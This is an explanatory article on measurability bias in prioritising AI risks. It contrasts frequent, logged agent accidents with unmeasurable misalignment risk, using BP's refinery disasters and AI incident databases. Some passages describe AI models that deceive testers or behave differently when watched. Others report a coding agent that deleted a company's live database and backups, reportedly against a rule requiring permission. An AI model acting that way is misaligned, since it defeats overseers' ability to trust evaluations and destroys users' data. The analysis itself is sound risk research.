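# Measurability bias in setting priorities among AI risks

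## What measurability bias is and how to tell it from sound judgement

Measurability bias is the tendency to give a risk more or less weight than the evidence as a whole warrants because the risk is easy or hard to measure. It can affect anyone, such as a hospital manager, a safety regulator or a general, who has to divide limited money and attention between harms that leave records and those that don't. The bias is a practical problem in AI because the most common accidents leave plenty of records, while the most feared accident has never happened.

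Suppose a company deploys AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps with little human direction. Occasionally an agent deletes files or overwrites a customer's database. The company logs these losses, knows roughly what each one costs, and can check whether a new safeguard reduces them. The company also adds slightly to the risk of misalignment, which is that an AI system might pursue aims that neither its developers nor its users intended, and cause a catastrophe. That risk has no annual rate or average cost, and specialists' estimates of its probability differ widely. When the company discusses its safety budget, the manager responsible for data loss can show a chart of past losses, while the colleague who worries about misalignment can only make an argument.

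*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries. It describes the goal of risk assessment as understanding how severe and how likely a potential harm is. The company has figures for both in the case of data loss. It can at least describe how severe a misalignment catastrophe would be, but nobody can estimate its likelihood from past events.

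### The streetlight and the body count

Measurability bias overlaps heavily with two older ideas. The first is the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where looking is easiest. It is named after a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. Social scientists have used the joke as a warning about method since at least 1964, when Abraham Kaplan wrote of "the principle of the drunkard's search". A research team shows the effect if it studies data loss because the logs are at hand, while suspecting that the larger danger lies elsewhere.

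People commit the McNamara fallacy when they base decisions on what they can count and treat the rest as unimportant or absent. Daniel Yankelovich, an American analyst of public opinion, coined the term in 1971, in a speech to marketing executives about a management style he associated with Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces his wording from the magazine *Sales Management* of 15 November 1971. Yankelovich described four steps. People first measure whatever they can measure easily, which he thought "ok as far as it goes". Next they disregard what they cannot measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Then they presume it is not very important ("This is blindness"), and finally they say it does not exist ("This is suicide").

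The company could take all four steps without anyone behaving stupidly. It counts deleted databases but leaves misalignment off its risk register, or enters it with an invented score of two out of five. After a year or two, staff treat the low score as a finding, and eventually someone tells the board that the risk does not exist because there have been no incidents.

Yankelovich was writing about business, but the standard example is the Vietnam War. Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger explain in MIT Technology Review's *The Dictatorship of Data* that the war was a contest of wills rather than territory, so the Americans could not track their progress on a map and counted enemy dead instead. In 1977, Douglas Kinnard, a retired army general, published a survey of the American generals. Only 2 percent of them considered the body count a valid way to measure progress, and one wrote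 that many units had grossly exaggerated their counts because people like McNamara were so interested in the figures.

The body count figures were unreliable, and even accurate ones would have been a poor measure of the enemy's will to go on fighting. Better record-keeping could have fixed only the first problem. In an often-told story from 1962, the air force officer Edward Lansdale urged McNamara to add an "x-factor", the feelings of the rural Vietnamese, to his list of indicators. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it because nobody could measure it.

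His methods had worked before. In the Second World War he belonged to a Pentagon team that counted things like spare aircraft parts, and according to Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger, more efficient procurement saved $3.6 billion in 1943 alone. Supply officers need to know how many spare parts they have, whereas the number of dead was used as a proxy for something else. McNamara never stopped defending counting: "things you can count, you ought to count". The remark is sound by itself, and it goes no further than Yankelovich's first step.

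*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with some 23,000 participants in all. Participants made managerial, policy and consumer choices that involved trade-offs between quantified and unquantified dimensions. They tended to give more weight to the quantified dimensions, a pattern the researchers call quantification fixation. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* gives the example of a patient with terminal cancer who must weigh life expectancy, which is given in months, against quality of life, which is not quantified. The experiments tested individuals, but organisations have committees and outside critics, which might dampen the effect or might equally reinforce it. The results therefore make measurability bias in AI policy plausible but don't demonstrate it.

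### Expected loss

Analysts who compare a frequent small harm with a rare large one usually start from expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the company's agents destroy data forty times a year, at a cost of $50,000 each time, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. Suppose also that they have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a misalignment catastrophe that would cost society $50 billion. The expected loss from a catastrophe is then $50 million a year, 25 times as much, even though the company would have about a 90 percent chance of going a century without one.

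All these figures are invented for the sake of the arithmetic, and the one-in-a-thousand does most of the work. Other values give other rankings:

| Assumed annual probability | Expected annual loss from catastrophe | Compared with data loss ($2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | 250 times as large |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | 25 times as large |
| 1 in 25,000 | $2 million | equal |
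| 1 in 1,000,000 | $50,000 | one fortieth |

The order of the risks reverses at a probability of one in 25,000. No data on AI could distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000, yet which one we assume determines which risk comes first.

Even a probability this uncertain should not be treated as zero. Someone who thinks one in a thousand and one in a million equally plausible should use the average of the two, which is about one in 2,000, and the expected loss is then $25 million. Almost all of that average comes from the higher figure, which is a good reason to ask where that figure came from.

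The size of a harm needs as much care as its probability, because there is no agreed threshold at which harm becomes catastrophic. Some definitions in AI policy begin at around fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage, others at thousands of deaths, and some expert surveys ask only about events that kill a tenth of humanity. A probability estimated for one threshold does not apply to another. The threshold also affects what anyone can measure, since many industrial accidents have killed fifty people but none has killed a tenth of humanity. The invented example uses a threshold of $50 billion, so applying an estimate made for a lower threshold without adjusting it would overstate the risk.

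### What a clean record can show

The absence of a catastrophe so far is some evidence about how likely one is. If each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of a catastrophe, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 0.05. If *p* were any higher, *n* trials would pass without a catastrophe less than 5 percent of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

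After 1,000 clean trials the bound is 3 in 1,000, or about one in 333. After 1,000,000 it is 3 in a million, or about one in 333,000. But if the company's agents carry out a million tasks a year, a bound of 3 per million tasks still allows three catastrophes a year. Dividing the year into smaller trials makes no difference, because one clean year gives a bound of about three events a year however many tasks it contained. To bring the bound on the annual rate below one in 25,000, the rate at which the ranking flips, the company would need about 75,000 clean years.

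Three in a thousand is also only an upper bound. It is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession does yield an estimate, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *s* events in *n* trials, which after 1,000 clean trials comes to one in 1,002. But it treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand, and few people would accept that assumption for a catastrophe. No clean record can justify a probability of exactly zero, a prohibition the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule. Someone who starts at zero will stay there whatever the evidence, because updating multiplies the starting probability, and zero times anything is zero. Yankelovich's fourth step amounts to breaking this rule.

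The assumption that trials are independent and identical deserves more suspicion than the algebra. If an inspector opens 300 parachutes at random and none fails, the bound of one in 100 applies to parachutes of the same make, but no longer applies once the factory changes the fabric. AI developers constantly replace one model with a more capable one and give it wider permissions, so a bound from trials of the old model doesn't carry over to the new one. Repeated runs of a single model aren't independent either, because every copy has the same flaws. If a flaw appears only in circumstances that none of a million runs included, the millionth run adds no more information about it than the first.

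### Why misalignment resists measurement

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Car makers can crash test vehicles to learn roughly what a real crash would do, and they can let drivers try a car where there is little traffic. If a fault slips through, it usually causes a few accidents and then a recall. If a misaligned AI system took control from humans, nobody could recall it. Researchers cannot safely stage that outcome even once, let alone repeat it to estimate its rate.

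A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while rivals failed drug tests. His doping came to light more than five years after his last win. Suppose that developers retrain a model to be less deceptive and then catch it deceiving less often. The retraining may have worked, but the number of detected deceptions would also fall if the model had become better at deception or at judging when it would be caught. Karnofsky grants that a model that deceives only when it expects to escape notice could still be useful if auditors are active in many real settings, but this leaves open how it would behave once auditors were no longer a threat to it.

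Even a machine with no aims can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road. Independent road tests can expose this kind of cheating, but the equivalent test for an AI system would be to give it a real opportunity to disempower people and watch what it does.

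Researchers also can't yet study the future systems that worry them, only the current ones. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky likens this to studying human medicine on laboratory mice. He wrote that the AI of the time was too weak to show the behaviour in question, such as deceiving and manipulating people. That premise was bound to become outdated quickly, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because decisions about future systems still have to rest on evidence from current ones, however capable those are.

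There are also ordinary measurement problems. Song and colleagues note that benchmarks miss much of the real world's complexity, and that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experimental design. They call for better quantitative methods, partly because these would reduce the need for large safety margins.

These arguments show that a passed test is weak evidence of safety. They are not evidence of danger, and they don't establish how likely danger is. A failed test is still informative, because a model that deceives its testers has shown that it can deceive, whatever later models do. Research on reading a model's internal computations may also narrow the gap between how a model behaves and what it is doing, so a risk that is hard to measure with current tools could become easier to measure as those tools change.

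### Frequent, measurable, well understood

Discussions of risk often conflate how frequent a harm is, how well it is measured, and how well its cause is understood. A harm may be frequent but unmeasured, as when agents introduce small errors into documents that nobody checks. Large asteroid impacts are rare but well understood, because astronomers can compute the orbits, and nobody needs a run of impacts to take the risk seriously. A company may also know exactly how many databases its agents deleted last year but have very little idea why. Whether that rate will hold next year, with a new model and new permissions, depends on the cause, which the company can't learn from the count.

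Measurability bias does the most damage when people mistake a precise number for one frequent harm for an understanding of a whole class of harms. For example, the rate of data loss may fall because backups have improved, but better backups don't affect what an agent is trying to do.

### A test for bias

It can still be right to give more weight to a well-measured risk, because measurement produces evidence. The judgement is biased when the weight follows the ease of measurement rather than the strength of the evidence. One test is to imagine the same evidence in a different form. If the company's engineers had described the data losses in words, equally reliably, and somebody had put a figure on the misalignment argument without adding any support for it, would the budget have changed? If so, the presence of figures influenced the budget more than the evidence justified.

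A company may spend nine tenths of its safety budget on preventing data loss because it has a safeguard that works, and nobody has offered it one that works against misalignment. That can be sound even if the directors believe misalignment is the larger risk, since the value of a safeguard depends on how much harm it prevents as well as on the size of the danger. It stops being sound when they justify it by saying that misalignment has caused no incidents, or when they decline to pay for research into better measurements because existing ones show nothing.

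The opposite error is to overweight a scenario because it is vivid. Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. A chain of five steps, each with an even chance given the ones before, has only about a 3 percent chance of happening in full. Comparing risks by expected loss magnifies the mistake. In the invented example, a manager who mostly accepts the one-in-a-million figure need only give about 4 percent credence to the one-in-a-thousand figure for the expected loss from catastrophe to equal that from data loss, and a well-told story can easily raise credence that far. Putting a number on the story does not help if there is no more evidence for the number than for the story. But a catastrophe may have many routes, so the improbability of one detailed scenario does not settle the probability of the whole class. Someone who dismisses misalignment because a particular story about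 it is far-fetched still needs to estimate the probability of the other routes.

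## BP's injury rates and the explosions they did not predict

The best documented case of measurability bias in an organisation comes from oil refining. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that BP had relied on the refinery's low personal injury rate, about a third of the industry average, as an indicator of overall safety.

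All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers. Contract workers had just returned to the trailers from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record, according to *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations, and ...* (2012), a U.S. Chemical Safety Board news release about a later disaster.

Engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material. BP was good at personal safety and wrongly concluded that it must be good at process safety too.

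### How the tower overflowed

Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while a closed valve stopped any from leaving. Sixteen minutes before the explosion the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not go off.

The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower and forced open the relief valves. It then flowed to a drum and stack of 1950s design, which vented to the open air without a flare to burn off the vapour. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The nearest trailer stood 121 feet from the drum.

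The disaster resulted from the condition of a level gauge, an alarm and a vent stack, and from where BP had parked its trailers. Workers could not have prevented any of it by wearing their seat belts and holding the handrail.

### What BP counted and paid for

BP's main safety figure was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. With 2,000 working hours to a year, the formula is

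rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) leaves deaths out of its version of the rate. BP included them but gave a death the same weight as an injury. At a site with 2,000 full-time workers, a death and a cut that needs stitches would each add 0.05 to the rate.

This figure affected pay through managers' personal performance contracts and a refinery bonus plan. In the contracts, health, safety and environmental measures typically made up less than 20 percent of the weighting. The safety measures were deaths, days away from work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents, and none of them covered process safety. In the bonus plan, cost targets counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent. The recordable injury rate was the plan's only safety measure in 2003 and 2004.

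BP did collect figures on process safety. The refinery's process safety group tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the share of safety repairs and other follow-up actions completed on time. That share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the group's manager said the decline came after the measure was removed from the bonus formula in 2003. Budget pressure may have contributed, so the decline is weak evidence about incentives, but the figures show that process safety could be measured. The number of times material escaped from pipes and vessels rose 52 percent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive.

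### The warnings

Managers also heard about the state of the equipment in plain words. The CSB traced warnings back many years, and these are among the clearest:

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Reviewers counted over 80 releases of hydrocarbons in two years and feared a major accident | BP spent mainly on docks, storage tanks and utilities, and neglected the process units |
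| 2002 | Engineers proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare | BP chose a cheaper option |
| 2003 | An inspector asked for a check on a furnace pipe in another unit | Nobody checked it, and in March 2004 a rupture caused a $30 million fire |
| August 2004 | The process safety manager showed that Texas City accounted for over 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year | Action plans concentrated on making workers follow rules |
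| January 2005 | Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees reported exceptional fear of a catastrophe | Managers accepted the findings and briefed supervisors in March |
| 10 March 2005 | Managers signed a work order acknowledging that the tower's level gauge needed repair | They put off the repair until after the startup |

Three workers died in two accidents at the refinery in 2004. Executives considered stepping in, but a BP vice president said they held back because the injury rates had improved. This is the most direct evidence of bias in the case, since it links the injury rates to a decision. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

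At the CSB's urging, BP commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance". The panel thought personal safety had in fact improved, and BP was not the only company to rely on injury rates. BP also had some relevant process data but apparently did not understand or accept what the data implied about the risk of a major accident.

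Cost-cutting is a competing explanation. Capital spending at Texas City fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, and BP's leaders in London demanded cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again for 2005. The CSB directly blamed cost-cutting, but the Baker Panel said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money. A company determined to save money might have ignored any safety indicator. But managers who cut maintenance still had to persuade themselves and their superiors that the refinery was safe, and the injury rate helped them do so.

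### Why the injury rate says so little about explosions

The first reason is that injuries and explosions have different causes. People fall because a floor is wet or they are hurrying, whereas a tower overflows because instruments fail and nobody notices. A campaign against unsafe behaviour can reduce falls without anyone inspecting a relief valve. The Texas City refinery expanded such a programme in 2004 and logged 48,000 observations of people at work, but the observers did not usually look at process hazards or management's actions.

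Explosions are much rarer than injuries, which makes the problem worse because managers are less likely to notice a change in the risk. A refinery with 2,000 workers might have 20 recordable injuries a year. If a safety campaign halves that number, managers can follow the decline month by month and reward the people responsible. If corrosion meanwhile doubles the annual chance of a fatal explosion from one in 50 to one in 25, the chance of getting through the next five years without one falls only from about 90 percent to 82 percent. Most refineries in this position would have no explosion in those five years and a better injury rate, so their managers would believe that safety had improved.

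Those managers may also have moved on before an explosion happens. The consultants at Texas City heard that managers watched personal safety closely because it counted for or against them while they were in the job. The consequences of neglected equipment might not appear until someone else had the job. The refinery had nine plant managers between 1997 and the Baker Panel's report in 2007.

Finally, rewarding a low injury count gives people a reason not to report injuries. The refinery's business plan for 2005 listed among its main risks that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. Some injuries may therefore have gone unrecorded, much as American units in Vietnam exaggerated their body counts. Even from complete injury records, BP could have learned very little about the tower.

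### Heinrich's triangle

BP's inference drew on an old theory. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that preventing the accidents at the base would also reduce major injuries. Heinrich also attributed 88 percent of accidents to unsafe acts by individuals. In 2001 managers at Texas City attributed 90 percent of injuries to unsafe acts and called for more workers to join the behavioural programme.

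Heinrich's original files are not available, so nobody can check how he arrived at the ratio. In 1969, Frank Bird analysed some 1.7 million accident reports and found one serious injury for every ten minor ones. The two men classified injuries differently, so their figures don't directly contradict each other, but they don't support the idea of a single fixed ratio.

Even a stable ratio for industry as a whole would not justify the inference. Suppose a site has 1,000 trips and 20 leaks a year, and on average one trip and one leak are fatal. If managers halve the trips while neglected pipes double the leaks, the number of minor events falls by 47 percent, from 1,020 to 540, but expected deaths rise from two to 2.5, half a death from trips and two from leaks. These figures are invented, but at Texas City between 2002 and 2004 the injury record improved while escapes of material rose by half.

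The idea is more plausible within a single kind of accident. Small leaks and large ones can come from the same corroded pipe, so preventing the causes of small leaks should prevent some large ones. In later editions, Heinrich wrote of accidents "of the same kind". Under that condition, a manager could not have used injuries from tripping to judge the risk of an explosion.

### The regulators made the same mistake

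In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. OSHA noted afterwards that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures, and told the President that it would consider catastrophic risk when setting priorities. In 1992 it issued a process safety standard, which it intended to enforce through long, planned inspections of high-hazard plants.

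From 1995 to March 2005, federal OSHA carried out only nine of those inspections in the industries it had singled out, which had over 2,800 facilities, and none was at an oil refinery. During the 1990s it had begun to collect injury data for individual sites, which improved its targeting of ordinary inspections. The CSB thought this probably also gave injury rates more influence over inspection priorities in general. By that measure, a refinery with a third of the industry's average injury rate would not look urgent.

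OSHA reasonably used injury rates to find places where workers were getting injured, but it was a mistake to let them displace a different kind of inspection, whose purpose OSHA had explained in 1990. Lack of expertise also contributed. An OSHA official said the agency had only one fully trained and experienced process safety team, with three or four inspectors. Other authorities did inspect by hazard. California inspected every refinery annually, and British inspectors spent 80 to 150 days a year on each of Britain's nine refineries.

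After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations at Texas City and fined BP $21 million. In the previous twenty years, it had collected $77,860 in penalties there.

### Macondo

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean. Eleven people died. Company officials had flown out to the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that caused lost working time. In preliminary findings published in 2012, CSB investigators saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City.

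In 2004 Transocean assessed the major accident hazards of the Deepwater Horizon and made 27 recommendations, almost all of them on personal safety. None dealt with a blowout or with gas entering the riser, the pipe that connects the well to the rig. The document that BP and Transocean used to reconcile their safety rules covered six personal safety topics, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection, but not loss of control of the well. The crew had no written procedure for the pressure test that was supposed to confirm that the cement had sealed the well.

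The 2004 assessment is more troubling than a badly designed bonus because it was about major accidents and nobody had to produce a monthly number, yet its recommendations still addressed the familiar personal hazards. A measure that an organisation has used for years may shape what its staff think of as a risk, even when they aren't measuring anything. It is also easier to recommend a fix for a personal hazard than for the behaviour of a deep well, which could explain part of the pattern.

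Transocean also tied pay to its safety measures, which were mainly recordable injuries and a score for the potential severity of incidents. After the blowout, it gave itself zero on the injury measure, but the severity score still allowed senior managers to collect safety bonuses.

The Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, had also relied on personal safety figures when it gave BP and Transocean a total of 15 safety awards. BP was a finalist for another at the time of the disaster.

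By then BP had known about the problem for at least three years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the third volume of its final report, concludes that BP had developed a robust risk management system after Texas City but that Macondo did not benefit from it. Individual performance plans still lacked process safety measures. BP had applied the lesson faster in its refineries than in its drilling operations, where it had a different contractor and regulator.

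The lunch in Texas City and the visit to the rig are known because disasters followed them. Many companies must have celebrated low injury rates on days when nothing exploded, so these two cases are not evidence that a good injury record signals a higher risk of explosion. They are consistent with injury rates being almost useless for predicting explosions.

### Counting leaks and overdue repairs

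The CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (an industry association) and the steelworkers' union create indicators for process safety. It wanted both lagging indicators, which count harm or failures after they happen, and leading indicators, which describe the condition of safeguards beforehand. The institute published its standard, Recommended Practice 754, in April 2010, the month of the blowout. The standard covered refineries and petrochemical plants but not offshore drilling.

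The standard keeps the triangle but builds it from process events. Companies report the top two tiers for comparison across the industry, and mostly use the lower two inside the plant. Texas City could have supplied an example for each:

| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences or above a large quantity | The $30 million furnace fire of March 2004 |
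| 2 | Smaller releases that still pass a set threshold | Lesser escapes among the 607 recorded in a year |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The tower's level rose above its gauge's range in over three-quarters of startups in five years |
| 4 | Performance of safety management | The unit had completed 31 percent of the actions arising from incident investigations |

It is much less clear whether the tiers have prevented explosions. In 2012 the chairman of the CSB called the standard a positive step but wanted more emphasis on leading indicators and more say for groups outside the industry. Serious refinery accidents continued. Corroded pipes failed and led to large fires at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012 and at a refinery in Philadelphia in 2019. These accidents do not show that the standard failed, because nobody knows how many there would have been without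 it.

Any proper test still has too little data. A refinery that averages two Tier 1 events a year has about a 14 percent chance of having none in a given year, even if nothing has improved. Combined counts from many refineries are steadier, but a manager needs to know about one refinery. Tier 3 and Tier 4 provide more data, but each plant defines many of these measures for itself, so plants are hard to compare.

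Texas City offers some support for the approach. Its process figures were bad and getting worse, and they marked it as the most troubled of BP's refineries while its injury rate looked good. This seems more impressive in hindsight than it was, because the Baker Panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five refineries, and only one had suffered such a disaster. Indicators like these can direct inspectors and money to dangerous plants, but they can't predict which plant will explode or when.

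The new indicators are also open to manipulation. Staff at Texas City had a habit of ticking boxes. They marked an outdated startup procedure as current and signed off critical steps that nobody had carried out. If BP had paid bonuses for completed safety actions, some managers would only have filled in the forms. An auditor who checks the equipment can tell whether the work was done, so the new indicators reduce the need for inspection less than they seem to.

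### How far the comparison with AI goes

A company that runs AI agents could repeat BP's mistake. It might tie bonuses to having fewer deleted databases and tell its board that its agents were becoming safer, when the improvement came from better backups, which do nothing about misalignment. Regulators who ranked AI companies by such accidents would be in OSHA's position.

Minor AI accidents and AI catastrophes may have less separate causes than injuries and explosions at a refinery. An agent might delete a database because it misread an instruction, or because it was pursuing a goal in a way its users would have forbidden. Accidents of the second kind could share a cause with a misalignment catastrophe, as small leaks share a cause with large ones. A single total for lost data would not distinguish between the two kinds.

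The comparison with AI risks fails because BP's managers had strong evidence of a specific danger but ignored it in favour of reassuring injury rates. Overfilled towers had released flammable liquid before, including at a Texaco refinery in Wales in 1994, and the stack at Texas City had already produced eight serious releases. Engineers understood how vapour clouds form and burn, knew that a flare was the remedy, and could estimate its price.

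Nobody has that kind of evidence about a catastrophe from misalignment. It has no precedent, there is no agreed account of how it would happen, and engineers can't list the parts whose failure would cause it, as they could list a gauge, an alarm and a stack at Texas City. Someone who gives the risk little weight may be making BP's mistake, or may find the arguments for it weak. Texas City shows that a good record on small accidents should not reassure us about a large one with different causes, but it doesn't indicate how likely the large one is.

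## Incident databases and the ranking of AI harms by recorded cases

BP calculated its injury rate from its own records. Nobody keeps comparable records for AI as a whole, so researchers who want to rank AI harms by what has already happened use public incident databases, which editors and language models compile mainly from the news.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors review them. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news reports. MIT researchers run a tracker that uses a language model to rate the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database.

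### From a deleted database to an entry

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The agent erased the data and its backups with a single command to Railway, a hosting service, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

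The public knows about the deletion because PocketOS founder Jer Crane described it in a post on X. He wrote that the agent, when asked to explain itself, "produced a written confession enumerating the specific safety rules it had violated". Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* adds that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the company recovered its data two days later.

Journalists wrote articles about Crane's post, and those articles were then used as evidence of the incident. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists the deletion as incident 1469, with three reports attached. One of them, *Report 7310*, is a Tom's Hardware article about the post. Articles that retell one post rest on one person's account, so having several of them doesn't provide independent confirmation. The editors put "reportedly" in the incident's title.

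A language model wrote the summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The summary mentions "significant data loss" but not the recovery of the data. The monitor's software writes each summary when it adds the case, so the summary may omit later news.

The accounts also differ about the cause. In the OECD's summary, the agent misinterpreted a routine task, whereas in Crane's account it ignored a rule against taking destructive actions without permission. The second explanation would be more relevant to misalignment, but the deletion counts as one incident under either. The agent's "confession" can't settle which is correct, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted.

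### What counts, and how severe it was

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. Editors check that each report describes a specific event in which AI played an important part and somebody was harmed or nearly harmed. To judge AI's part, they usually ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The PocketOS case easily meets these criteria, but a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on does not.

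The guide normally excludes forecasts, speculative scenarios and failures that stay inside testing. These rules suit an archive of events, but they exclude much of the current evidence about misalignment, which comes from experiments and argument. If a model deceives its testers in a laboratory, editors might file the finding separately as an "issue", a hazard that has not yet led to an incident. A test that harms outsiders can still count as an incident, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

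The OECD's monitor has a wider scope because it also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). A commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD reports about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025, so totals from different databases are not comparable.

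An incident's severity is harder to code than its occurrence. An early scale in the AI Incident Database ran from "negligible", for a minor inconvenience, to "critical", but editors applied it to only a small part of the collection. When *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* appeared in 2024, 214 incidents had been classified under a newer harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

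MIT's tracker deals with the backlog by automating incident classification. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes how a language model first summarises the reports and identifies the harms, then rates the severity of each harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The model rates severity from that structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents were rated one or two points away from a human's rating, which is a lot on a five-point scale. Mylius also doesn't claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm.

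The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the current total at 1,600 incidents. There seems to be no reliable figure for the share that involves agents. Editors of the AI Incident Database apply an agent tag when a system has carried out consequential steps with tools or delegated authority. But they don't have to add it to older records, so a share calculated from the tag would probably be too low. Around half of all reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, so agents are unlikely to be a majority.

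### The case for ranking by harm done

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that priorities should rest on harm to real people. They write that most frameworks for managing AI risk assess a company from the inside, by whether it has followed a list of procedures. A company can complete the list while its product hurts people in ways the list's writers did not foresee, and the people affected usually had no part in writing it.

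A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. The families lost money and suffered unequal treatment. A record of what happened to them is better evidence of danger than a certificate that the agency had followed its procedures. Outsiders can also dispute harm records, whereas a company's internal audit may never become public.

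This is a strong argument for recording incidents and for consulting the people they hurt. Whether researchers can also use the records to rank harms depends on how they turn the records into numbers.

### AI Harmonics

Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of cases in the AIAAIC Repository, an open collection of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation gives a type of harm, such as physical or financial, and the group that suffered it. The nine-level severity scale ranks harms by who was harmed rather than how badly. Artists are at 1, businesses at 3, workers at 5, vulnerable groups at 7, government at 8 and the general public at 9. If the scale is taken literally, a minor nuisance to the public is more severe than the death of a worker. The researchers call the order illustrative and let users substitute their own.

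The AIH index for each type of harm is the area under a curve. The curve runs from the lowest-ranked group to the highest, moving right by each group's share of the annotations for that harm and up by one equal step per group.

Suppose there are only three groups (businesses, users and the public, ranked 1 to 3) and that ten cases of one type of harm fall on them two, three and five times. The curve passes through (0, 0), (0.2, 1/3), (0.5, 2/3) and (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.6. The same result comes from a simpler formula:

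AIH = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of groups = (2.3 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.6.

The index is therefore the average rank on a different scale. Vei and colleagues recommend it because it requires only an order of severity, not exact distances between levels, but averaging ranks treats every step in the order as equally large. The index also does not depend on the number of cases, since a thousand cases divided in the same proportions would again give 0.6.

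Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, or an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9. Physical and psychological harms followed at 0.73, and financial and business harms came last at 0.51. This order hardly changed when the researchers swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups. But when they tried the most extreme orderings, the score for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. They scored highest largely because the scale put government and the general public at the top.

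The researchers also deleted up to 80 percent of the annotations at random, and the highest and lowest categories stayed the same. This suggests that the sample was large enough. It doesn't show how the ranking would change if a whole kind of harm were missing, because random deletion leaves some annotations of every common kind.

### The Lorenz zonoid study

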